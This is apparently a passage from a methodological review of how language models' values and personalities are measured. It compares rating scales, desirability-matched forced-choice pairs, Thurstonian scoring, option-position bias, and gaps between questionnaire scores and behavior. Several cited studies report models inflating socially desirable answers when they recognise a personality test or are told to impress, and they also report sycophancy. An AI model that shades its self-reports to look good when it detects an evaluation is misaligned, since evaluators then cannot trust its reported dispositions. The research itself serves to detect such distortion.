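*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter list of six themes, such as performance and social good. The themes came from models' own descriptions of a well-functioning AI rather than from Schwartz's theory. Eleven models each ranked them 20 times by importance to their own functioning. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement among a single model's rankings ranged from .66 to .98 and was above .90 for most models. Agreement across models was .72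 for five of the themes. The sixth, agency, came last in all 220 rankings.

Some of this agreement could come from the order of the themes in the prompt. The paper defines the themes in the order social good, performance, ethics and responsibility, adaptive capacity, relational integration, and agency. The models' average ranking is the same except that ethics and responsibility moves up to first place. If the prompt used the paper's order, a model could come close to the shared ranking by copying the list. Shuffling the themes between runs would show how much of the agreement depends on their order.

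In a separate study, 75 models rated the same themes from 0 to 10, which shows what each format leaves out.

| Theme | Average rank (11 models) | Average rating (75 models) | Average rating (376 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 1.51 | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 2.09 | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 2.65 | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity | 4.27 | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration | 4.48 | 8.83 | 6.88 |
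| Agency | 6.00 | 1.79 | 3.55 |

The models' ratings and rankings put the themes in the same order, but the distances between themes differ. Ethics and adaptive capacity, both rated near the top of the scale, are less than a point apart in the ratings but almost three places apart in the rankings. Relational integration and agency are seven points apart in the ratings but only one and a half places apart in the rankings. People also rated agency lowest, but they put it 3.5 points below the average of the other themes, while models put it 7.5 points below. A ranking would place agency last for both and would not show that difference.

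No published study appears to have given the same steered model both ratings and best-worst sets. That comparison would help interpret results like those of *Dual Mechanisms*, which reports only the target value's raw score. If the steering vectors mainly raised all ratings, the target value would be picked as best no more often than before. If they changed the model's priorities, the target would start to rank above values it used to rank below, unless it was already picked as best in every set. Researchers would also have to shuffle the order within each set and test the unsteered model in both formats.

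## Forced choice between statements matched for desirability

A respondent who wants to make a good impression raises the ratings of admired values more than other ratings, and may lower those of values that sound selfish. This changes both the level and the profile of the scores, but centering corrects only the level. Suppose a model rates five values twice, first candidly and then to impress.

| Value | Candid rating | Rating to impress | Centered, candid | Centered, to impress |
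|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 6 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Universalism | 4 | 5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Achievement | 4 | 4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Power | 3 | 2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

The mean rating rises by only 0.2, so centering takes 0.2 off each score and leaves most of the distortion. If the second set of ratings came after a prompt meant to raise benevolence, the centered gain of 0.8 would look like successful steering.

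In the simple model of a rating, the pull toward admired answers adds a term that differs from item to item:

rating = true importance + shift + w × desirability of the item + noise

Here w is the strength of the pull. Subtracting the mean rating removes the shift but leaves w × (the item's desirability − the average desirability). Best-worst sets have the same weakness when their items differ in desirability. But if a respondent compares two equally desirable statements, the desirability term is the same for both and cancels, whatever the size of w. Psychologists therefore build forced-choice tests from pairs of statements matched for desirability.

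### Early evidence in language models

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 answered 20 questions per batch instead of one, its scores on a five-point scale rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell by 0.85 for neuroticism. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Llama 3's scores changed by 0.98 standard deviations between one question and ten, and Llama 2's by only 0.18.

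Models probably inferred from larger batches that the questions were a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality test from five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test changed its answers about as much as showing it five questions together.

Emphatic answering doesn't explain the pattern well. GPT-4's extraversion score rose by 0.73 from 3.00, the midpoint, where stretching the scale has no effect. Acquiescence alone doesn't explain the pattern either. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, GPT-4's shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations but kept its direction, whereas a habit of agreeing would have pushed the scores the other way. Some of the drop may come from misreading, because the reversed items contained negations, which models often misread. These models are now several generations old,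 so the sizes of their shifts are weak evidence about current models.

### The same 60 statements, rated and paired

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether matched pairs reduce the problem. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate a standard list of 100 personality statements from 1 to 9 for how desirable each characteristic is in an adult. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the two models' average ratings correlated at .993. On a separate sample of 100 trait adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with published human ratings. This is good evidence that the models judge the desirability of single words much as people do, but somewhat weaker evidence that they do so for whole statements.

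The researchers dropped two statements about voting, and an optimization program chose 30 pairs from the remaining 98. Each pair had to combine two different traits, with each of the five traits appearing 12 times and each of the ten combinations of traits three times. The program first minimized the largest desirability gap in any pair, then the sum of the squared gaps. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties". Both statements in the first pair scored 9.00, the maximum, so they could still differ in desirability in a way the scale couldn't measure.

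Okada and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, play the same 50 invented people. They drew five trait scores for each persona so that the traits correlated as they do in humans, then turned the scores into descriptions with words such as "very" and "a bit". The models answered as every persona in both formats, both when told to be as honest as possible and when told to give "a really good impression". In the rating format, the model judged how accurately each of the 60 statements described the persona, from 1 to 7. In the paired format, it said which of two statements was more accurate and by how much, from 1 (left much more) to 7 (right much more), with 4 for "about the same".

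After estimating the traits from the answers, the researchers subtracted each persona's honest score from its good-impression score and calculated

effect size = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts across personas

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so positive values always mean a change for the better. These figures are not in the same unit as Salecha and colleagues' human standard deviations, because a small shift can produce a large effect size if it is nearly the same in all 50 personas.

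| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Shifts under the good-impression instruction (nine models × five traits) | All 45 in the admired direction | Much smaller, often near zero |
| Average effect size for most models | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Correlation with the personas' intended traits | Usually higher | Mostly .50 or above |

Okada and colleagues treat effects up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a format whose effects exceed 0.5. The shifts under ratings were about as large as those in a 2023 meta-analysis of people told to fake, although that analysis pooled different tests and scoring methods. Every model shifted less with pairs, and the reduction was generally largest for the models that had shifted most under ratings.

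With pairs, several models still shifted by more than a negligible amount, so some distortion remained. The paired questionnaire also yielded half as many answers, which makes the trait estimates noisier and the effect sizes smaller. That can't explain the whole difference, though, because halving the number of answers reduces the effect size by at most 30% if a comparison is as informative as a rating.

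The experiment measured how much models changed their answers when told to impress, which partly reflects how well they follow instructions. A model may also flatter its persona when told to answer honestly, and neither of the study's measures would detect this. The effect size compares answers under the two instructions, so a distortion present in both cancels out. The correlation with the intended traits doesn't change if the model adds a constant amount to every persona's scores.

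### One pair under Thurstonian item response theory

Counting how often a respondent chooses each trait's statements would produce ipsative scores, since a win for one trait is a loss for another. Okada and colleagues used Thurstonian item response theory instead, which is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and treats each choice as evidence about hidden quantities. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* defines the hidden appeal of a statement to a respondent as:

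appeal = average appeal + loading × trait + error

The loading is how strongly the statement's appeal depends on the trait. The respondent picks whichever statement has more appeal at that moment, so only the difference matters. Take the pair "Treat all people equally" (agreeableness) and "Complete tasks successfully" (conscientiousness). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of choosing the first statement is

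P = Φ[(difference in average appeal + loading₁ × agreeableness − loading₂ × conscientiousness) / √(error variance₁ + error variance₂)]

where Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability. Suppose that both statements have the same average appeal and an error variance of 1. Dora scores 1 on agreeableness and 0 on conscientiousness. Erik is one point higher on both. The table gives the probability that each picks the agreeableness statement in three kinds of pair.

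| Second statement in the pair | Loadings | Dora (1, 0) | Erik (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Complete tasks successfully" | 1 and 1 | 76% | 76% |
| "Complete tasks successfully" | 1.5 and 0.5 | 86% | 96% |
| "Don't see things through" | 1 and −1 | 76% | 98% |

With equal loadings, the choice can't distinguish Dora from Erik, because adding a point to both traits leaves the difference unchanged. With unequal loadings, Erik's higher level affects the choice. A statement that counts against conscientiousness distinguishes them even better, because higher levels of both traits then make the same choice more likely. The statistical model is fitted to many such pairs to estimate the trait levels that best explain all the answers together. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one respondent can be higher than another on every trait.

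Okada and colleagues refine the method by using the degree of preference as well as its direction. They estimate how large a difference in appeal separates "slightly" from "moderately" more accurate. They also analyze all nine models and both instructions together, which puts the scores on one scale.

According to *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, these scores assume independent errors and, in the usual simple design, statements that each measure a single trait. The traits may correlate. The loadings are normally estimated from a sample of respondents who differ on the traits. Fifty personas played by nine models provide this variety, but repeated runs of one model without a persona provide little of it.

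*Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* points out that comparing every possible pair takes 105 questions for 15 items and 435 for 30, so practical tests use only some of the pairs. Short tests of few traits can give unreliable scores or leave the statistical model without a unique solution. To address this, *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* simulated tests that mix two-statement comparisons with ordinary ratings. Ratings carry information about a respondent's overall level, but they also allow desirability to influence the answers again.

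### Matching hides the overall level

The pair that best separates Dora from Erik is also the easiest to fake, because anyone who wants to look good will choose the statement about treating people equally over the one about not seeing things through. Matching for desirability excludes such pairs. In all 30 of Okada and colleagues' pairs, either both statements describe the admired end of their traits or both describe the other end. Twelve pairs are technically mixed, but all of them involve neuroticism, on which a low score is the admired one.

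If a model exaggerates all five good traits equally, its answers to these pairs will therefore change only as far as the loadings differ. Under ratings, the good-impression instruction improved scores on all five traits in every model. The small shifts under pairs may mean that the models had less opportunity to fake, or that they presented each persona as better on all five traits and the format couldn't register it. In either case, the format is equally useful to an auditor who wants scores that don't move when a model tries to impress, but it would also miss a real improvement in all five traits.

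The recovery results don't settle the matter, because the personas' traits were correlated. Once neuroticism is reversed, the average correlation between two traits is .31. The share of the variation between personas that lies in their overall level is therefore

(1 + 4 × .31) / 5 ≈ .45

Scores from a format that measured the remaining 55% perfectly but missed the overall level entirely would still correlate with the intended traits at about √.55, or .74. Okada and colleagues call .70 or more strong recovery and .50 to .70 acceptable, so a paired test could reach the top band without measuring whether a persona is high or low on everything. Ratings usually recovered the profiles better, perhaps partly for this reason and partly because they had twice as many answers.

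Losing the overall rating level matters less for a questionnaire about value priorities, since centering discards that level anyway. Pairs matched for desirability would improve on centered ratings by also removing differences between value scores that arise because some values sound better than others.

### When ratings and choices agree

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, found that using forced choice instead of ratings made little difference. They described each of 50 fictional characters to GPT-5.4 with 40 personality ratings and put the characters in 500 emotional situations, such as being bullied at work while a new colleague watches. In one version, the model chose whether the character would hide the feeling behind a different display (surface acting), change the feeling itself (deep acting), or show it (genuine expression). In the other,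 it rated from 1 to 5 how likely the character was to respond in each way. They then correlated the results with the characters' traits.

| Trait and strategy | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, deep acting | +.60 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness, genuine expression | −.57 | −.52 |
| Conscientiousness, surface acting | −.45 | −.28 |
| Emotional stability, deep acting | +.52 | +.50 |
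| Emotional stability, genuine expression | −.52 | −.50 |
| Agreeableness, deep acting | +.14 | +.24 |
| Agreeableness, genuine expression | −.07 | +.19 |
| Agreeableness, surface acting | −.28 | +.12 |

Every association that was significant in either format had the same direction in both. Four of the 15 correlations changed sign. Two of these involve agreeableness, which correlates positively with all three ratings. The model may have rated every response as slightly more likely for an agreeable character, which it could not do when it had to choose, but the correlations are too small to be sure.

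The agreement counts against the idea that rating scales distort every result. It is weaker evidence about desirability, because the three responses were not matched for it. Without any persona, on a subset of 50 situations, GPT-5.4 chose deep acting 68% of the time and surface acting 10%. Saim and Jiang suspect that surface acting sounds undesirable. If so, this would lower both its ratings and how often the model chose it, and the two formats would agree because they share the bias.

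Okada and colleagues both paired their statements and matched them for desirability, but they did not test pairs made from the same 60 statements without regard to desirability. If the good-impression instruction shifted answers to those unmatched pairs as much as it shifted the ratings, the benefit would come from matching and not from comparison. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (2025) found that its forced-choice test separated models better than a rating scale did and depended less on temperature, but neither advantage shows that the choices are free of social desirability.

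### Option labels, positions and counterbalancing

Paired questions have biases of their own. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values built on two-option scenarios, quotes a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another". With language models, the new effect is likely to be a preference for a label, such as "A", or for a position in the list.

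Zheng and colleagues separated preferences for labels from preferences for positions in 2024, in multiple-choice tests that Didenko and colleagues review. On questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four options, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 favored C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. Moving the labels to different positions hardly reduced the imbalance. Removing them lowered an index of how unevenly the models treated the options from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B. In these models, the label mattered more than the position. Other studies have found preferences for later options, so a researcher can't assume whether a new model will favor earlier or later ones.

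The bias can be large enough to outweigh the content of the statements. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, which Didenko and colleagues also cite, GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 91.67% of the time under some prompts. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias.

Counterbalancing means asking each question in every arrangement that matters and combining the answers. Suppose a model compares a benevolence statement with an equally admired self-direction statement on the seven-point scale used by Okada and colleagues. Let D be its real preference for benevolence and b its pull toward the right-hand side:

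answer with benevolence on the right = 4 + D + b

answer with benevolence on the left = 4 − D + b

As with reverse-keyed items, D is half the difference between the answers, and b is half their sum, minus 4. If the model answers 6 in the first order and 3 in the second, its preference for benevolence (D) is 1.5 and its bias toward the right side of the scale (b) is 0.5.

When the model must choose one statement outright, position bias makes a real preference look weaker even after counterbalancing, as it does in best-worst sets. A model that follows the content in 20% of its answers and otherwise picks the first option will choose its preferred statement only 60% of the time, averaged over both orders. A steering method that only made the model attend more to the options' content would appear to strengthen that preference. Researchers should therefore report how often the model changes its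 choice when the order changes, both before and after steering.

Okada and colleagues assigned statements to the left or right at random, and Saim and Jiang shuffled their three options. Randomization prevents a systematic advantage over many questions but leaves chance imbalances in any one questionnaire. Asking each question in both orders removes these imbalances but doubles the number of questions. With four options, rotating them so that each appears once in every position takes four versions of each question, and testing every possible order takes 24.

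Repeating a question in the same order is a poor substitute for varying the order, because the bias repeats too. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one sample to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365. Another comparison used GPT-4 as a judge of texts. At the same cost, varying the order produced 62.5% agreement with the reference judgments, slightly more than the 60.9% from extra samples in a fixed order.

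### What a matched value questionnaire would need

None of these tests used value items. Okada and colleagues compared statements about personality, and Saim and Jiang compared ways of handling emotions. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so applying the method to them raises a problem that personality tests largely avoid. If people find benevolence more admirable than power, part of the reason is that they value it more. Matching on desirability could therefore remove some of what the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

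Statements matched for desirability can still measure personal priorities, because people can approve of two values equally but care more about one. Raters would judge how good each statement makes a person look, and respondents would say which of two equally flattering statements describes them better. But each statement must still express the value it is meant to measure. "It is important to her to be rich" has no obvious match in desirability among statements about caring for others. A writer could replace it with a more flattering statement about leading a team well, but leadership also suggests achievement and concern for the team, so researchers would learn little about a model's attitude to wealth and control if it chose that statement. Okada and colleagues also caution that desirability depends on culture, so pairs matched in one country may be unbalanced in another.

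The existing questionnaires don't contain enough statements. Okada and colleagues had about 20 candidates for each of five traits, while the PVQ-RR has three items per value. A design with just one pair for each combination of values would require the following:

| Values measured | Pairs | Statements per value | Questions with both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 90 |
| 19 | 171 | 18 | 342 |

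The pool of candidates would have to be larger still, because many statements would have no match. A language model can answer 342 questions without getting tired, but people can't easily do so. Human answers would still be the best check that each statement measures its intended value, so researchers could give each person only some of the pairs and estimate the loadings from the whole sample.

For a steering study, the loadings should stay the same before and after the intervention, or the scores will not be on a common scale. The researchers would also need to test personas with known value priorities, to confirm that the pairs recover those priorities, and to instruct the model to make a good impression, to measure how much distortion remains.

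A forced-choice questionnaire matched for desirability could help explain a gain in an admired value. Suppose steering raises a model's centered rating of benevolence. If the model also begins to choose benevolence over equally admired statements about self-direction or security, social desirability is an unlikely explanation. If its choices stay the same, social desirability is plausible, though a real rise in all admired values together would produce the same result.

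## Questionnaire scores against choices and free text

Steering can change a model's answers to a value questionnaire without changing the advice it gives. Several teams have therefore compared models' questionnaire scores with the replies the models choose or write. Better scoring can remove some, but not all, of the disagreement they found. Three hypothetical models illustrate the disagreement that better scoring can remove.

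| Model | Raw security | Mean rating | Centered security | Picks the cautious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 4.5 | 3.5 | +1 | 20% |
| C | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2 | 30% |

The models with the highest raw security scores are the least cautious. This is an error of scale use, because model A rates everything high. After centering, the scores match the choices perfectly.

Centering doesn't correct a mismatch between the priorities a model reports and the ones it acts on. Suppose model B rates security a point above achievement but usually picks achievement when it has to choose between them. Subtracting 3.5 from both ratings leaves security a point ahead, so the ratings still don't match the choices. Centering can therefore improve a comparison of several models on one value, but not a comparison of several values within one model.

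### Four ways of asking in STONIC

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over the use of AI. Twenty were models trained to follow instructions, and 15 were base models, which only continue text. Each configuration rated prepared responses one at a time using the PVQ's six answer labels, chose one response from each pair with the pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own advice. It also answered the PVQ-40 separately.

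To get value profiles from the situations, the researchers used the judge model that Ye and colleagues had trained to measure values in free text. They scored the prepared responses and the free answers for support of, or opposition to, each of Schwartz's ten values. For each configuration, they then correlated the rankings of the ten values between formats.

| Profiles compared | Configurations with usable answers | Median rank correlation | Range |
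|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | .73 | −.38 to .95 |
| Choices and free text | 23 | .50 | .13 to .70 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | .44 | −.48 to .66 |
| PVQ-40 and free text | 14 | .04 | −.18 to .46 |

Each correlation is computed across the ten values of a single model, and centering doesn't change the order of those values, so it could not raise the .04. The published PVQ-40 averages also appear to be centered already, since their mean, weighted by the number of items per value, is almost exactly zero (−0.02).

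The rating format doesn't obviously explain the PVQ-40's disagreement with the other measures either. If it did, the PVQ-40 should at least resemble the other ratings, which used the same answer labels. In the published average profiles, the order of values on the PVQ-40 correlates at only .10 with the order from rated responses, .15 with free text and .42 with choices. This is a rough check, because different sets of models contributed to each profile.

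Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the texts were scored. Universalism ranks second on the PVQ-40 but ninth in free text. The judge detected universalism in only 4.5% of the answers, but nearly always found support for it in those answers. It detected self-direction in 28% of the answers, where support was much more mixed. The free-text score averages over all answers, so a value that rarely comes up gets a low score even if the model always supports it. If the values were ranked only by support in the answers where the judge detected them, universalism would come first and self-direction ninth.

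The judge also missed many values. It found none in 47% of the answers, sometimes even when a model had explicitly recommended protecting the environment. On 200 answers that people had labeled, it was only slightly better than chance at detecting which values were present (.585 on an index where .5 is chance). Another scorer, given the same extracted statements, ranked universalism first. The other three correlations in the table may look better partly because the same judge scored both sides of each comparison.

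One result doesn't depend on value labels. When a model had rated two responses to the same situation, it later chose the higher-rated one about 70% of the time (the median of 17 configurations, with ties counted as half). The result passed all the researchers' checks in ten of the 17, and the median for those ten was 73%. Ratings can therefore predict choices when both concern the same concrete responses. The near-zero correlation shows only that ratings of general portraits of people did not predict the values that one scorer found in advice about particular situations.

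### Advice scenarios and a 10% baseline

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced VALACT-15K, a set of multiple-choice questions built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every request, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided each request's 20 actions into five questions, each with four options that express different values.

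In one scenario, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of their family traditions.

A value's score is the percentage of all questions in which the respondent picks the action representing that value, minus 10 points. Random guessing would produce 10%, because each value appears in two of the five questions about a scenario and a guesser would pick it a quarter of the time when it appears. The ten values' percentages must add up to 100%, so their average is also 10%. Subtracting 10 points therefore looks like centering, but its purpose is to set zero at the level of guessing, not to correct for how a respondent uses a rating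 scale.

| | PVQ-40 | VALACT-15K |
|---|---|---|
| Score before subtraction | Average rating, 1 to 6 | Share of choices, 0% to 40% |
| Amount subtracted | The respondent's own mean rating | 10 points for everyone |
| Effect on the order of one respondent's values | None | None |
| Effect on differences between respondents | Can shrink or reverse them | None |

Subtracting 10 only moves the zero point. As in best-worst scaling, the question format has already removed the respondent's general level of concern.

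In the study, ten models and 47 people in the United States answered the PVQ-40 and the scenarios, and the PVQ-40 scores were centered. The correlation between questionnaire and scenario profiles was .41 for people and .32 for models. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are averages over respondents or correlations between group averages. Either way, they are calculated across the ten values, so centering doesn't change them when the questionnaires are complete.

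The difference between people's correlation of .41 and models' .32 is weak evidence that models are less consistent. Correlations across only ten values are imprecise, and each person answered about 107 scenario questions, while most models answered all 15,000. When a question was repeated, people chose the same option only 69% of the time. This noise lowers the correlation for individuals, so their underlying consistency may be higher than .41.

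Huang and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as a gap between knowing and acting, but another of their results suggests a different explanation. Averaged over respondents, the scenario profiles of people and models correlated at .99, and those of any two models correlated at .99 or more. Respondents may have agreed so closely because some options are better advice. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still propose a meeting with the boy's father because it is more likely to help than a reminder about family traditions.

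If the actions written for some values tend to be more sensible, the scenario scores partly measure the quality of the options. Experts matched actions to values with 91% accuracy on a sample of 50 questions, but an action can express its value clearly and still be bad advice. A test of this explanation would use options matched for how sensible they sound, as Okada and colleagues did with the desirability of personality statements.

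### How likely a model is to write a reply

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models by calculating how likely each is to write each of the 520 *Value Portrait* replies, which earlier human ratings had linked to values. This avoids both multiple-choice questions and the labeling of free text. To score a value, the paper averages the log-probabilities of that value's replies within each situation, then across situations.

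The resulting order of the ten values correlated at .31 on average with the order from the PVQ-40 and at .28 with the order from the 21-item version. The two questionnaires correlated with each other at .74. Scores for three of the models show that scale use and mismatched priorities do not always go together. The mean ratings and centered scores are recalculated from the published raw scores.

| Model | Mean rating, PVQ-40 | Benevolence, raw | Benevolence, centered | Rank correlation of PVQ-40 with reply probabilities |
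|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.75 | 2.12 | +0.37 | .45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.10 | 5.62 | +1.52 | .72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.31 | 6.00 | +0.69 | −.08 |

Qwen2.5-7B rated nearly everything low and Qwen3-30B rated nearly everything high. Centering reduces the difference between their benevolence scores from 3.9 points to 0.3, so most of the difference came from how they used the scale. Centering does not change the last column, where Qwen2.5-7B's ratings match its reply probabilities fairly well and Qwen3-30B's do not match at all.

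Qwen3-30B also gave the maximum rating to every item for five of the values, so no scoring method can recover its order among those five. Scoring can therefore correct errors of scale use only if the ratings still differ between values.

Song and colleagues also looked for a pattern that a standard correction could remove. In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power ranked higher by reply probability than on the PVQ-40. But the other values ranked higher in some models and lower in others, so no single adjustment would make the questionnaires match.

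Improving the questionnaire might help more than improving the scoring formula. The models often identified the value a PVQ-40 item measured, but almost never the value linked to a *Value Portrait* reply. When Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to make the values they measured less obvious, the questionnaire scores agreed more closely with the reply probabilities.

Reply length also affects the probabilities, because a longer reply has more words to predict and so usually has a lower total probability. When the researchers averaged the log-probability over tokens (the word pieces that models process), the correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from .31 to −.04. This strengthens their conclusion that the profiles differ, but it also shows that a model's "behavioral" profile depends heavily on how length is handled.

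The replies for different values also come from different situations. If most replies about hedonism come from questions where every reply is improbable, hedonism gets a low score regardless of the model's preferences. Subtracting the average log-probability of all five replies to the same question would remove this difference between questions, much as centering removes a respondent's mean rating, but the main score doesn't include this step.

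Human data support the study's expectation that the two measures should be related. The researchers divided the people who had rated the *Value Portrait* replies into groups and predicted each group's ratings from links estimated in the other groups. People identified more with replies that fitted their own questionnaire profiles. The replies are therefore related to what the questionnaires measure in people, even if their probabilities are a poor measure of a model's preferences.

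### How well people's values predict what they do

Defenders of questionnaires can point out that people's answers predict their behavior imperfectly too. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition values were strongly related to matching behaviors, but security, conformity, achievement and benevolence values only marginally. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, report that earlier research usually found weak to moderate links. In their own sample, the links were stronger among people who considered the value important.

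Even these links may be overstated, because much of the research relies on people's own reports of their behavior. According to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, values are more closely related to reported behavior than to observed behavior because people want to appear consistent.

This defense is limited because most of the human studies test whether people who value tradition more than others also follow traditions more often. STONIC tests whether the values one model rates highest are also the ones it expresses most. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, so a weak correlation between people's values and actions doesn't show that .04 is normal. The .41 for people on VALACT-15K is a closer comparison, and the models' .32 was not far below it.

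A further defense is that general values should appear in many actions taken together. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) explain that someone who values benevolence doesn't act benevolently on every occasion but is more sensitive to situations that call for it. A fair test would therefore cover many situations in which the value is at stake. STONIC has enough situations, but its dilemmas rarely raised universalism, at least according to its main judge's scores.

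Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that specific questions can predict a model's behavior better than broad ones. They asked 11 models either about broad personality traits or about their intentions and attitudes toward a particular task, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a risky game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the specific answers correlated with behavior at .40 on average for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), which is within the range found in people. The most predictive personality traits reached only .06 to .07.

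When questionnaire answers and behavior were tested in separate conversations, the link between them held for honesty but broke down for sycophancy. A model that can see its earlier answers may simply act consistently with them, so researchers should test the two in separate conversations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap even with a questionnaire designed for models.

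Choices between written responses can also mislead. In STONIC, the order of the options significantly affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data to test. Ten favored the first option and eight favored the second. In another test, all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own earlier answer to the prepared ones. If a steered model wrote one of the options, the model might choose that option because it resembles the model's own writing, regardless of the value expressed.

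### Whether changes carry over

Researchers who steer models need to know whether a change in questionnaire scores comes with a change in behavior. Song and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training changed the reply probabilities in similar ways across the four pairs (an average cosine similarity of .78). Within each pair, however, the change in PVQ-40 scores was unrelated to the change in reply probabilities (−.10). A developer who judged the training by the questionnaire would have misread its effect on these replies.

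Persona prompts also affected questionnaire scores and reply probabilities differently. Telling models to answer as, say, an older or a left-wing person changed their PVQ-40 scores in roughly the direction of real differences between such groups (correlation .60). The changes in reply probabilities showed no such pattern (−.03). Unlike a correlation within one profile, these correlations can change with centering, because a persona may raise all ratings or lower the probability of all replies at once.

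Explicit value prompts seem to affect choices. On VALACT-15K, four models picked the action that best reflected a named value 89% of the time. When Huang and colleagues instead told them to act as a person who strongly held the value, accuracy fell by up to 6.6 points, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the options were written to express particular values, so the models mostly had to recognize the right one, whereas in ordinary advice a model has to come up with the action itself.

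Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested value prompts on a wider range of answers. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly valued, for example, power, then gave them the PVQ-40 and five measures of personality and behavior, including donations and everyday habits. The links between values and the other answers resembled those in people, with an average correlation of .59 between the models' pattern of links and the human one. When the prompt contained a completed PVQ-40 instead of a description of the value, the average correlation was .42.

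Most of these measures were also questionnaires, so a prompt that made a model rate everything higher could have strengthened the links between them. Centering the value scores would remove that effect, but it would not show whether a model that reports helping others more often gives more helpful advice.
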